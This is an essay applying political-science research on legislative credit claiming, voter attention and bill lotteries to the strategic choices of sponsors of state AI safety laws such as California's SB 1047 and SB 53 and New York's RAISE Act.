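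Participants in these experiments never learned that a funding request had failed, so they could still hope the money would come. A governor's veto publicly ends that hope. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the credit available while a bill is moving through the legislature than of the credit left after it fails.

Together with the email experiment, they also suggest that a sponsor can claim credit for the same bill several times. A sponsor can announce its introduction, a committee vote, its passage and its signing. The sponsor of a strong bill can make most of these announcements too, as long as the bill keeps advancing, since only the signing depends on the governor.

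Sharing credit may hurt a legislator less than Mayhew supposed. In the experiment with 1,074 people, some participants read that the representative had announced the grant together with a senator. When both politicians belonged to the participant's party, the representative's approval rose by 37 percentage points, compared with 34 when a representative of that party announced the grant alone. The difference is small and uncertain, but there is no sign that sharing the announcement reduced the gain. A legislator who stands beside the governor at a signing may likewise keep most of the credit.

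### What changes when voters have a yardstick

Readers might ignore the size of a grant because they don't care about it, or because nobody has told them what counts as large. The result would be hard to change in the first case, but one extra sentence in a news story could change it in the second.

Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker (2022), in *How Voters Use Contextual Information to Reward and Punish*, ran a survey experiment to separate these explanations. They told respondents how much grant money a legislator had claimed credit for and how it compared with the average grant awarded that year. With this benchmark, respondents thought better of legislators who had secured relatively large grants.

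Respondents punished legislators for below-average grants more than they rewarded them for above-average ones. A comparison can therefore hurt a legislator with a small achievement more than it can help one with a large achievement.

This favours the second explanation, lack of context, at least for money. It also means the earlier results depend on the information people usually have. Brown University's summary of the study, *How Voters Use Contextual Information to Reward and Punish* (2021), connects the result to the decline in local news coverage of members of Congress, which leaves many voters with less to judge them by.

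The size of an AI law is harder to judge than the size of a grant. Voters can rank grants by dollars, but laws differ in their duties, penalties, deadlines and enforcement. SB 53 looks large compared with having no law and small compared with SB 1047. Both comparisons are accurate, so a voter's verdict could depend on which one they hear.

Calling a law "first in the nation" compares it with those of states that have done nothing, which is more flattering because any duty at all is then above average. As more states pass laws, a sponsor who copies an existing one can no longer make that comparison and may have to offer something extra.

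We would expect provisions like New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's outside audits if sponsors worried about looking below average, but also if they simply wanted stronger laws. We therefore can't tell from these provisions which motive was at work.

Opponents and disappointed supporters can tell voters that an achievement is small. Grimmer and colleagues found that calling a grant wasteful lowered support for the legislator who had claimed credit for it and changed how people judged that legislator's earlier claims. Calling an AI law toothless might have a similar effect, particularly if the critic names the stronger bill that came before it. But voters have to hear the criticism, and companies that prefer light rules have little reason to complain that a law is too weak.

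### From local grants to regulation

All of this evidence concerns particularised benefits, and an AI law brings no money to a district. If voters gave no credit for such a law, it wouldn't matter whether they could judge its strength.

In his Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *All Politics is Local*, Johnston (2015) tested Mayhew's view that broad policy earns legislators little credit. He first examined what survey respondents said they liked about their representative. The share who mentioned local benefits had stayed fairly flat since the 1970s, while the share who mentioned particular policies had risen steadily. Reliable voters, activists and donors were the most likely to give policy reasons.

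Johnston then ran experiments on how people respond to representatives who focus on broad policy, and found that claims based on policy could work as well as claims based on local spending. In a second set of experiments, participants read a simulated news story about two unnamed incumbents competing for the same redrawn seat. They often preferred the incumbent with a record on policy, but this depended on the issue and the policy's position on it.

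Candidates seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In advertising data from the 2008 elections, Johnston found that appeals to broader legislation were more common than claims about local spending, by both number of broadcasts and dollars spent. Spending on ads about policy achievements was also consistently associated with how people voted, though this may be partly because candidates with popular records have more to advertise.

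In June 2012, Congress passed a transportation bill with about $100 billion in local spending, and members of both parties quickly issued press releases about construction projects at home. The bill also reformed student loans and expanded flood insurance, and many members, particularly Democrats, claimed credit for those parts too.

Legislators can apparently earn credit for policy, which removes one obstacle to applying the research on grants to AI laws. Another obstacle remains. Johnston compared policy achievements with local spending, and different policies with each other, so these findings don't show whether people reward a weak version of a policy as much as a strong one.

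*Credit Claiming* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, concludes that voters may value effective lawmakers but do not see credit claiming as a credible signal of effectiveness. This seems to conflict with the email experiment, in which announcements of grants improved a representative's rating for passing legislation. One possible reason for the difference is that voters find a grant to the local fire department easier to believe in than a politician's account of his own role in a law.

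The experiments on grants also provide some evidence about policy, because they varied who received the money. Claiming credit for funding Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care including abortion, raised approval among liberals by 53 percentage points and among conservatives by less than one. Claiming credit for funding a gun range lowered approval among liberals by 23 points and appeared to raise it among conservatives by 16, although that increase could be due to chance. Claiming credit for funding fire departments, police or roads raised approval among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

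These people barely reacted to a 400-fold difference in dollars, but they reacted strongly to what the money was for. If this carries over to regulation, voters who hear about an AI safety law will mostly respond to its subject and to which side the sponsor seems to be on. A law requiring AI companies to be careful may have few opponents, like the money for the fire department. If the parties take opposite sides, it could become more like the money for the gun range.

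A modest law might earn its sponsor credit in two ways. Voters may be unable to see that the law is modest, in which case information about its weakness would reduce the sponsor's credit. Or they may see that it is modest and like it, because they want some rules for AI companies but are wary of heavy ones. Johnston argues that legislators who claim credit for centrist policy achievements can avoid alienating moderates. For voters who prefer a modest law, information about its limits might increase the sponsor's credit.

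### What support for an AI law measures

Polls about AI bills do not usually settle this question. In June 2025, for instance, a figure of 84 per cent support for New York's RAISE Act circulated, but such figures depend heavily on who commissioned the poll and how the question described the bill. Someone who hears that a bill would make large AI companies publish safety plans, with no mention of costs or objections, has little reason to oppose it.

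The support in June 2025 was for the bill as it stood before Governor Hochul negotiated the amendment that weakened it, so it doesn't show whether New Yorkers would have thought less of the later version. At most, it shows that a stronger bill could also be popular, which suggests that public opinion did not force the sponsors to weaken theirs.

To learn whether a law's strength affects how much credit legislators get, a poll would have to describe a weaker law and a stronger one and ask about the legislators who passed them. Asking people which law they prefer would help but would not be enough, because most people might prefer the stronger law when they see both and still give full credit to a legislator when they hear about only the weaker one. The experiments on grants found much the same difference between readers who had a benchmark and readers who did not.

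Many voters may also support AI rules without caring much about them. A voter may approve of the rules when a pollster asks, then choose a candidate because of housing costs or immigration. For such a voter, an AI law is at most a small point in the sponsor's favour, whether the law is weak or strong. Pollsters can't tell from a high support figure how many voters are like this. They need to ask which issues matter most to voters, preferably without mentioning AI first.

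There is good experimental evidence that people respond weakly to the size of a grant when they have nothing to compare it with. A frontier AI law is harder to measure than a grant, and few voters will have read one. So a sponsor could probably weaken an AI bill considerably without losing much credit among ordinary voters, as long as it still sounds like an AI safety law. This inference is plausible but untested.

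People who follow AI policy closely are the least likely to reward a small achievement as much as a large one. Advocates and donors who remember SB 1047 can compare a new law with it, and Johnston's surveys suggest that activists and donors care more than most people about a representative's policies. If they react as the respondents in the benchmark experiment did, the sponsor of a weak law could lose some of their support. But they also know that SB 1047 was vetoed, and may think a sponsor who got a bill signed on the second attempt deserves more credit than one who held out and got nothing.

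Even full credit for a law may not win a legislator many votes. Members of Congress with the best records of moving bills into law do no better in general elections than less effective members, according to *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025).

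## Who hears a lawmaker's claims, and does passing laws win votes?

Effective lawmakers do no better in general elections, even though voters say they like representatives who get laws passed. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*. Voters may hear legislators' claims and not believe them, or they may never hear them. Better proof might help the sponsor of an AI law if voters doubt the sponsor's claims, but it won't help if they never hear them. In that case, any reward for the law has to come from someone other than those voters.

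### What constituents know

In *Do Constituents Know (or Care) about the Lawmaking Effectiveness of their Representatives?* (2021), Butler, Hughes and colleagues compared people's opinions of their own representative with that member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which measures how far the bills a member sponsors advance through Congress and into law. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) report in a January version of their paper that the 2021 study found essentially no correlation between the score and how effective constituents thought their member was.

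When constituents learned how productive their representative was, approval rose for effective members and fell for ineffective ones. In some cases the effect was nearly as large as the approval gap between a representative from the respondent's own party and one from the other party.

The information in that research came from a neutral source. Politicians may be less convincing when they say the same thing about themselves.

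### A model of claims

Simas and colleagues model the problem with a small formal model. A politician serves one term, and a second if voters re-elect him. An effective politician can easily do what voters want, such as passing a bill, while an ineffective one must spend time and effort *c* to do it. Each term in office is worth *b*. Voters have a probability *p* of noticing what the politician did, and they remove him if they notice that he did nothing.

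An ineffective politician who does the work gets two terms, each worth *b*, minus the effort *c*, or 2*b* − *c*. If he does nothing, he gets the first term for certain and the second only if voters fail to notice. They notice with probability *p*, so he expects *b* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The work is worth doing when *c* is less than *pb*. If a term is worth 100 units of effort and voters notice 3 per cent of the time, he will put in at most 3 units to earn their support.

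Politicians in the model can then make claims, which take almost no effort to post online. If voters can't check a claim, every politician makes it, and sensible voters ignore it. If opponents, journalists or interest groups expose false claims, lying makes voters more likely to notice that the work wasn't done, so politicians claim only what they have done. This gives three sets of predictions.

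| Are the claims believable? | Do voters see them? | Do effective members claim more? | Do members who claim more have higher approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last row needs an extra assumption, because a politician whom voters never hear has no reason to be truthful with them. Simas and colleagues suppose that interest groups, journalists, fellow legislators and others are also listening, and that they can check a claim and punish a false one. They add these audiences informally, outside the mathematics.

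### Fourteen years of posts and newsletters

To test the predictions, the researchers used software to identify credit claims in email newsletters, tweets and Facebook posts by members of both chambers of Congress from 2009 to 2022. Counting each member once per two-year session gives 3,814 observations. Members claimed credit for work on policy in about 11 per cent of the messages and for local spending in about 2 per cent. The average member made 473 claims in a session.

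On average, members who achieved more also claimed more credit. A member with twice the effectiveness score of another made roughly 12 to 18 per cent more claims, depending on the platform. The pattern was weaker but still held when the researchers compared the same members over time. When a member's score doubled, they made about 9 to 11 per cent more claims. House members who obtained more money for local projects in 2021 and 2022 also claimed more credit for local spending.

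In the January version of the paper, which used six years of tweets and newsletters, Simas and colleagues found that the share of messages claiming credit explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in effectiveness. They called much credit claiming "cheap talk" and doubted that voters find the claims credible. They reversed both judgements in the November version, which used more years of data and different statistical models.

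The evidence in the two versions is easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Effective members claim more credit on average, but the difference is so small that voters would learn very little about a representative's record by counting his claims.

The researchers then matched the claims to approval ratings in the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey. When they compared the same member across sessions, they found no clear link between the member's total claims and approval among voters of the member's own party, voters of the other party or independents. In simpler comparisons, members who claimed more were less popular among independents and voters of the other party. Simas and colleagues suspect this reflects differences between members who post a lot and those who don't.

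Any benefit the estimates failed to detect is likely to be small. Even at the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, doubling a member's claims would raise approval among independents by only about 0.01 points on a four-point scale. The paper describes its estimates as the effect of a 1 per cent increase in claims, but the calculation uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so this description makes the effects look about a hundred times too large.

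Policy claims did slightly better than claims overall. Members had higher approval among independents and voters of the other party in sessions when they made more policy claims. Doubling those claims was associated with a statistically significant rise of 0.01 to 0.02 points on the four-point scale. Claims about local spending were associated with lower approval in eight of nine analyses, the opposite of what Mayhew's examples of dams and post offices would suggest. Simas and colleagues tentatively suggest that voters may think such money serves special interests.

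Policy claims performed better than spending claims, which is mildly good news for the sponsor of an AI law. But 0.02 points on a four-point scale would rarely decide an election.

### What happens when people do see the message

Two survey experiments avoided the problem of attention by showing people the messages directly. In August 2022, 1,000 respondents each saw mock tweets from three of four fictitious state representatives (two Democrats and two Republicans). Each tweet claimed credit, took a position, attacked or praised a party, or advertised something such as a newsletter. Respondents then rated each representative's ability to pass legislation, willingness to serve constituents and loyalty to the party, and said how satisfied they would be with his or her performance.

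Taking a position did as well as claiming credit. Respondents seem to have assumed that a politician who talks about an issue is working on it, which Simas and colleagues call "hyper-credibility". Partisan messages did worse on satisfaction. The results for advertising are less clear, because the paper's text ranks it below both credit claiming and position taking, but the results table shows slightly higher ratings for advertising than for position taking.

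The credit claims in this experiment were vague. One fictitious Democrat said he had met medical leaders and was ready to continue his work on healthcare. A fictitious Republican said he would eat dinner at one of the family-owned restaurants he had fought to protect from high taxes. Unsurprisingly, readers made little distinction between these messages and a statement of opinion.

The researchers therefore made the claims more specific in a second experiment, with 1,380 people, in July 2023. On childcare, legislators who only took a position said that families must come first. Others claimed credit by announcing either $360,000 for local daycare centres or a House vote to pass their own bill. Respondents rated legislators who made either claim as more effective than those who only took a position, but the gains were about 0.03 for money and 0.02 for legislation on a scale from 0 to 1. Claiming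 credit for money also raised satisfaction slightly, while claiming credit for legislation had no clear effect on it.

An exploratory comparison found these gains only for the Democratic legislators. Republicans who claimed credit did no better than those who stated a view. The difference could reflect the topics of the messages or an expectation that Republicans will restrain spending. The researchers had not predicted the difference, so it needs a separate test.

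Respondents also said whether they thought the legislator meant what he said or was telling voters what they wanted to hear. Nearly 60 per cent of those who saw a credit claim of either type chose one of the trusting answers. Respondents trusted statements of position about as much and partisan messages less.

Like the research on grants, these results suggest that a sponsor who wants only voters' approval has little reason to do the work of passing a law. But two of the four messages about legislation announced that a representative had introduced a bill, and two announced that a bill had passed. The experiment didn't separate the two kinds, so we can't tell how much passing a bill affected approval. None of the messages described a bill that imposes rules on companies, as the AI laws do.

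### How few people see it

Simas and colleagues estimate that between 1 and 5 per cent of constituents follow their member of Congress on social media or subscribe to a newsletter. Surveys give higher figures, but people tend to exaggerate such habits. In one survey, 10 per cent of Americans said they followed their member on social media, and in another, from 2012, 14 per cent said they had signed up for their senators' emails. Other researchers linked survey respondents' Twitter accounts to administrative records and found that in 2017 and 2018 only 2.4 per cent of Twitter users in the average member's district followed that member.

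Facebook's records suggest a similar audience. In 2021 and 2022 the average House member had a following equal to less than 5 per cent of the district's population, and the median was below 2.5 per cent. Some of those followers lived outside the district. The average post got about 892 views, compared with 229 for a post claiming credit for policy work and 112 for one claiming credit for local spending. In a district of roughly 760,000 people, 229 views would be 0.03 per cent of the population even if every viewer lived there.

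A message that works in an experiment may barely change a lawmaker's average rating if few constituents see it. The articles about road funding raised readers' ratings of a senator by 5.5 points out of 100. If 3 per cent of constituents saw a message with that effect, the average rating across the constituency would rise by less than 0.2 points.

State legislators probably have an even harder time. Simas and colleagues made the fictitious politicians in their first experiment state representatives because people know so little about state legislatures that they were unlikely to notice the deception.

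These figures cover only politicians' own channels, not press releases or campaign advertisements. A governor's signature on the first law of its kind can also make the national news, but readers may remember the law and the governor without ever learning who wrote the bill. Campaign advertisements are more likely to make people remember the sponsor's name, since they also reach voters who follow no politicians. In the data Johnston studied, the link between advertisements and votes was clearer for advertisements about policy achievements than for those on other subjects. But advertisements cost money, so a sponsor who wants voters to hear about an AI law may first have to impress donors.

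### Primary elections

Treul, Thomsen and colleagues argue in *The Primary Path for Turning Legislative Effectiveness into Electoral Success* (2022) that a legislative record may matter more to primary voters because they follow politics more closely than the general electorate. According to Simas and colleagues' summary, the paper offers some evidence that ineffective members of Congress do worse in primaries. Effective members would then have an advantage in primaries that disappears by the general election.

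Treul and colleagues write that the link also depends on the "broader informational environment" of the primary. A record can help only if somebody, such as a local newspaper, an interest group or the candidate, tells voters about it.

The January version of the study by Simas and colleagues complicates this explanation. It found no meaningful relationship between the amount of credit claiming and approval among either primary voters or people who follow politics closely. Both results could be right, because a good record may help in a primary through endorsements, donations and the decisions of potential challengers, even if primary voters don't read the member's posts. Few people vote in most primaries, so this help could matter a lot.

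The research concerns incumbents defending their own seats. A state legislator running for Congress faces many voters who may never have been constituents, and so may depend even more on other people to explain what the legislator's record means.

### Lotteries for the right to propose a bill

Legislators who are good at passing laws may also be good at campaigning or sit in safer seats, so comparing them with less effective legislators is a weak test of whether passing laws wins votes. In some parliaments, a lottery decides who gets to propose a bill, so researchers can compare winners and losers who should otherwise be alike.

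Canada's House of Commons has held such a lottery since 2004. At the start of each parliament, officials draw the names of all members who are neither ministers nor parliamentary secretaries to set the order in which they may propose a bill or motion. The parliament ends before everyone has had a turn, but nearly all members whose turn comes make a proposal.

Loewen, Koop and colleagues (2014), in *A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success*, used the lotteries in the two parliaments that sat between 2004 and 2008. Members of the governing party who won the right to propose received about 2.7 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than those who didn't. Opposition members gained nothing. Members of the governing party are better placed to get a proposal adopted, so voters appeared to be rewarding results.

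The pattern did not recur in four later parliaments. In each, governing-party members gained less from winning the lottery than other members did, although chance could explain the difference. Across all six parliaments, with more than 1,200 members, the right to propose raised a member's vote share by an estimated 0.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.4 to 1.6). For governing-party members, the estimate was close to zero, even though the House adopted 63 per cent of their proposals and 23 per cent of the opposition's. If voters rewarded members for getting proposals passed, governing-party members should have gained more than the opposition.

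At the upper end of the range, the right to propose would still have been enough to change the result in about 5 per cent of the races. Sevi and Green (2025), in *Legislative reciprocity*, describe the electoral effects as muted and report that only about 5 to 8 per cent of Canadian voters say their preference for an individual candidate influenced their choice. American voters may give more weight to the candidate. Many Canadian proposals are also minor, while a first law on frontier AI is major news for at least some people.

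Members of Parliament behave as if proposals matter. According to Sevi and Green, more than 70 per cent of members who offered private members' bills in the parliament of 2008 to 2011 advertised them on their own websites. This fits Mayhew's premise that politicians act on what they believe about elections, without waiting for proof. Mentioning a bill on a website also takes very little effort.

In New Zealand's lottery, members enter bills, and about once a month officials draw one or two out of around 40. In *Luck of the Draw*, Williams and Indridason (2017) found that survey respondents thought better of constituency MPs whose bills had been drawn. The survey measured approval, not votes, so this finding doesn't conflict with the Canadian results.

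In a conference draft of the same study, Williams and Indridason (2014) explain that the survey didn't record where respondents lived, so they could match respondents to an MP only if the respondents could identify their own MP. Such people probably follow politics more closely than average, so a bill may have improved the MP's standing with them but not with anyone else.

The draft also shows that members with narrow majorities entered more bills, as did those in a weak position on their party's list, the ranked list of candidates from which New Zealand fills its proportional seats. They did so even though most members' bills fail. Only three of 38 became law in the 2005 to 2008 parliamentary term. A bill takes a backbencher little effort, and the government controls nearly everything else that happens in the chamber, so Williams and Indridason suggest that backbenchers have few other options.

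### Other people who might be listening

In New Zealand, party members and officials decide a candidate's place on the list, so list rankings can show whether colleagues reward legislative work. In the 2014 draft, each different bill an opposition MP entered was associated with a rise of about two places on the party's list at the next election, while each bill from a governing-party MP was associated with a fall of about one place. The evidence is weak, because the opposition result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance and the governing-party result could easily be chance. A move of one or two places would also not affect whether most MPs kept their seats.

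The difference between the parties is still suggestive. An opposition party can use a member's bill to embarrass the government, whereas a governing party may see the bill as a challenge to its own programme. The sponsors of the first AI laws were Democrats in states with Democratic governors, so they were more like members of New Zealand's governing party. Forcing their own governor into an unpopular veto could annoy colleagues whose help they wanted later, but they could all claim credit for a bill the governor was happy to sign.

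In *Legislative Entrepreneurship in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2000), Gregory Wawro asked whether members who put the most work into developing bills and building support for them gain votes, campaign money or promotion. He found that the clearest benefit was promotion within the House, with little sign of a reward from voters. Fellow legislators are well placed to judge this work because they see who drafted the text, found the votes and kept the coalition together.

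A legislator who plans to leave for another office has less need for promotion in the current one. As candidates for Congress, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores would have had more need for endorsements and money. Donors and activists might give these to a candidate for passing a law, since Johnston found that both groups cared especially about policy and were no more likely than other people to mention local benefits.

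Donors can also help a legislator reach many more voters. A few hundred people who know about an AI law can pay for advertisements that hundreds of thousands of voters see, and those advertisements need not mention AI. Opponents can do the same, and AI-related groups spent money on the 2026 elections. A law that most voters have never heard of can therefore affect how many of them hear from its sponsor's campaign or the campaign against it.

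Journalists are another audience. The draft by Williams and Indridason quotes a New Zealand Herald writer who thought that success in the ballot could turn an obscure backbencher into a national figure. His example was Sue Bradford, whose bill against smacking children made her one of the best-known MPs in the country. The controversy over that bill helps explain the attention. A modest AI bill that companies accept gives reporters less conflict to cover, though being the first of its kind partly makes up for this.

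Simas and colleagues recommend that researchers study these other audiences, but they didn't measure whether donors, journalists or colleagues read the claims or acted on them. Their results are consistent with legislators addressing such people, but also with staff posting about whatever the member has been doing because posting takes almost no effort. We can't tell from the posts alone which explanation is right.

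Passing a law takes months of negotiation and can make powerful enemies. A barely detectable gain in voter support seems too small to justify that work. The sponsor either expects a larger reward from people who are paying attention or wants the law for its own sake, as a legislator worried about AI catastrophes would.

### What changes when the audience is informed

Few ordinary voters would notice if a sponsor weakened a bill, but an informed audience makes its content matter again.

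Extending the model of Simas and colleagues shows why a small audience may matter more to a politician than a large one. In the model, the most a politician will give up to please voters is the value of their support multiplied by the chance that they notice. As a made-up example, suppose the support of ordinary voters is worth 100 to a bill's sponsor and that of safety advocates only 5. If one voter in a thousand and nine advocates in ten would notice that the bill had lost its audit requirement, keeping it is worth 0.1 to the sponsor in voter support and 4.5 in advocate support. The sponsor might therefore defend a clause that hardly any voter knows about.

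However, informed people don't all want the same clause. AI companies read bills at least as closely as advocates do, and a company that would have to pay for the audit may work against the sponsor who insists on it. If its opposition hurts the sponsor as much as the advocates' support helps, the sponsor gains no political advantage from the clause. Knowing what a bill contains makes people react to its strength, but whether that pushes the sponsor towards a stronger or weaker bill depends on whose support the sponsor needs.

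A modest law can serve its sponsor well under these conditions. Advocates who lost the fight for SB 1047 may accept disclosure rules as progress, and companies that already publish safety frameworks may find the rules easy to follow. Party colleagues avoid a quarrel with the governor. The sponsor gets some credit from each group. A stronger bill might have earned much more credit from advocates but only opposition from the others.

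This version of the credit argument is more demanding than the one about inattentive voters. It implies that sponsors should be able to explain their concessions to specialists and should fight hardest for provisions that specialists value and other powerful groups can tolerate. It also implies that sponsors who depend on different people will write different bills. A sponsor who raises money mainly from people worried about AI catastrophes has more to lose from a weak law than one who needs a governor's endorsement.

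When informed people credit a lawmaker for a bill, the reward should appear in endorsements, donations, press coverage and promotions, and might affect votes only indirectly. A sponsor could gain all four rewards from an AI law and still lose an election over housing costs.

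## Why pass a modest bill rather than hold out for a stronger one?

A sponsor who wants endorsements, donations or press coverage from an AI law must decide how strong to make the bill. A stronger bill may impress advocates more, but it draws more opposition and is less likely to become law. Putting numbers on this choice helps show which considerations matter most.

### The expected payoff of a bill

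Suppose a sponsor cares only about political reward. The expected payoff of a bill is then:

*p* × (*F* + *v*) + (1 − *p*) × *T* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the bill becomes law, *F* is the credit for enacting any bill, and *v* is the extra credit for enacting a strong one. *T* is the reward for fighting for a popular bill that fails, and *c* is the loss from the opposition that the bill provokes. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

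| | Modest bill | Strong bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enactment, *p* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Credit for enacting anything, *F* | 10 | 10 |
| Extra credit for strength, *v* | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of opposition, *c* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Payoff if failure earns nothing (*T* = 0) | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Payoff if failure earns something (*T* = 6) | 9.5 | 6.1 |

With *T* = 0, the modest bill is worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.5 = 8.3 and the strong bill is worth 0.3 × 13 − 2 = 1.9. Each extra point of *T* adds 0.7 to the strong bill's value and 0.2 to the modest bill's, because the strong bill fails more often. The gap of 6.4 therefore shrinks by 0.5 per point, and the strong bill is worth more only if *T* exceeds 12.8.

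That condition is demanding because the modest law earns only 11 when the governor signs it, so the sponsor would have to gain more from a veto than from a signature. This doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. If strength earned no extra credit and both bills met the same opposition, the sponsor would do better with the strong bill only when *T* exceeded *F*. In the example, the extra credit for strength lowers that threshold by 0.2 and the extra opposition raises it by 3.

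In the experiments on road funding, readers rewarded senators nearly as much for requesting money as for securing it. If the same were true of failed bills, *T* would be close to 10, and the modest bill would still lead by 10.3 to 8.9. That lead is small enough that a sponsor who is little bothered by criticism or has few enemies might reasonably choose the strong bill.

The chance of enactment matters far more than the extra credit for strength. With *T* = 0, the strong bill matches the modest one if its chance of passing rises from 30 to about 79 per cent. If that chance stays at 30 per cent, the extra credit for strength would have to rise from 3 to about 24, more than twice the credit for passing any bill. Advocates who read bills closely can raise *v*, but probably not by that much.

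### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener explained his choices in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast episode from a few weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He described SB 1047 as a liability law: a developer that skipped safety tests would be exposed to liability if something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 was largely a transparency law.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener started again with SB 53, which kept the two least controversial parts of the earlier bill, the plan for a public computing cluster and the protections for whistleblowers. Newsom had convened a group of experts, and Wiener said he would consider adding to the bill once they reported. When their report came out in 2025, Wiener added its recommendations to SB 53.

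The bill therefore became stronger after he introduced it. A sponsor who wanted only to get a bill signed could have stopped at the first version, which dealt with computing power and whistleblowers. But that version would have been hard to present as the country's first AI safety law, so the additions strengthened his claim to credit as well as the policy.

SB 1047 also shows that weakening a bill doesn't always save it. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had made big amendments, including to the shutdown requirement, mostly in response to developers of open-source models. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

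SB 1047 drew powerful opponents. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those who lobbied against it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, which Wiener said had never happened to another of his bills. Their opposition was a political problem for Wiener, a state senator who would soon run for Congress himself.

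Wiener called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said he had lost supporters over it. But he also said he had expected a typical technology bill, with some opposition and some negotiation, so his decision to introduce the bill doesn't show that he cared enough about the policy to accept those losses.

SB 53 drew less backlash, but it still drew some. The New Republic reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill, for all his documents about it. A draft executive order from President Trump later singled out SB 53 as "burdensome".

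A failed bill also brought some reward. Wiener said that polls, including one run jointly by supporters and opponents of SB 1047, put support near 80 per cent, and that technology workers stopped him in the street to thank him. He conceded that AI mattered less to his constituents than housing or healthcare. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, was sceptical about such polls and compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world. For ordinary voters, then, *T* was probably positive but small.

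The formula treats the choice as a single decision, but Wiener tried the strong bill first and the modest one a year later. With the same illustrative numbers and *T* = 0, that sequence is worth 1.9 + 0.7 × 8.3, or about 7.7, close to the 8.3 from starting with the modest bill. If a failed bill earns even one point, trying the strong bill first is worth slightly more.

This assumes that delay does no harm and that the first failure doesn't hurt the second attempt. In California the failure may even have helped, because Newsom's experts gave Wiener a list of measures that Newsom would be embarrassed to reject. So a sponsor interested only in credit might well have introduced SB 1047 first and the modest bill second, which makes introducing SB 1047 weaker evidence of conviction than it looks.

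### New York's penalties

In New York the sponsors faced a different decision, because the legislature had already passed the stronger version of the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul negotiated her amendment. By then the sponsors had been through most of the fight with the bill's opponents. They could accept her terms and be nearly certain of a law, or refuse and risk a veto.

With the numbers in the table, accepting is worth 11 to the sponsor. Refusing is worth 13 if the governor signs the bill unchanged and *T* if she vetoes it. Refusing therefore makes sense only if the chance that she is bluffing and will sign is above 71 per cent when *T* is 6, or above 85 per cent when *T* is 0.

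The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. For a company at the law's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from 2 per cent of annual revenue to 0.2 per cent. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

A sponsor seeking credit would accept lower fines in exchange for a shorter reporting deadline. The shorter deadline distinguishes New York's law from California's and takes one sentence to explain, whereas few voters can judge the size of a fine. The sponsor's opponents can still quote the original, higher maximum fine in a campaign, however. A sponsor who cared only about safety might make the same trade, because even the original maximum of $10 million for a first violation would hardly deter a company with revenue in the billions, and an early report of an incident could let officials act in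 time.

### What the governors wanted

A bill's chance of enactment depends heavily on the state's governor. Governors want credit both for protecting the public and for protecting an industry that brings their state jobs and tax revenue. They would prefer not to sign a bill that annoys the industry more than it pleases everyone else.

A bill based on the report of Newsom's expert group allowed him to present himself as acting on safety without having ignored the industry. By Wiener's account, the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. The New Republic points out that one member, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, ran an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

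*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes similar choices he made that month. He signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. He also vetoed several bills that labour unions had supported, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI. But he signed a law that forbids employers to leave firing decisions to AI alone, so he was willing to accept some outright prohibitions.

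If a governor has a limit in mind, the chance of enactment stays high as a bill gets stronger, then drops once the bill passes that limit. The best plan is to write the strongest bill the governor will sign, but it is hard to find out where the limit lies. SB 53 could begin small and grow because the experts' report gave Wiener a good idea of Newsom's limit. This explanation works even if the sponsor cares about the bill's strength, as long as the governor might veto it.

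### When politicians prefer to disagree

Some political scientists would expect more holding out than the formula suggests. In *Strategic Disagreement* (1995), John Gilmour argued that politicians often turn down a compromise even when both sides would prefer it to existing law. A compromise can anger their most committed supporters, spoil the chance of a better deal later, or remove a difference between the parties that would have been useful at the next election. Each of these effects raises the value of *T*.

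Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty modelled a related tactic in *The Politics of Blame* (2001). In their model, voters aren't sure how extreme the president is, and Congress may try to make him look out of touch by deliberately sending him a popular bill that he will veto. This can leave the two sides with no law even when both would have accepted a different bill. They found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes, as the model predicts.

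The tactic of making a governor look extreme works best against an opponent. The sponsors of the first AI laws belonged to the same party as their governors and had little to gain from it, so those laws are a poor test of the blame model.

A US Senate vote on data centres is a better test. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes a bill that would have required state regulators only to consider making companies pay for the energy infrastructure their data centres need. The House had passed it 417 to 3. Weeks before the 2026 elections, all but four Senate Democrats voted against taking it up, and it fell short with 57 votes in favour. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called it a "toothless messaging bill" and demanded mandatory rules.

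The vote kept the issue alive and denied a success to Senator Jon Husted, a Republican who had promoted the bill and was in a close race in Ohio, as Gilmour would predict. This also helps explain why House and Senate Democrats acted so differently on the same text. The minority could block the bill in the Senate but not in the House, where voting against it would have looked bad and achieved nothing. But Schumer's stated reason may also have been sincere. Someone who believes that an optional rule will reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a mandatory one should vote against it, regardless of the election.

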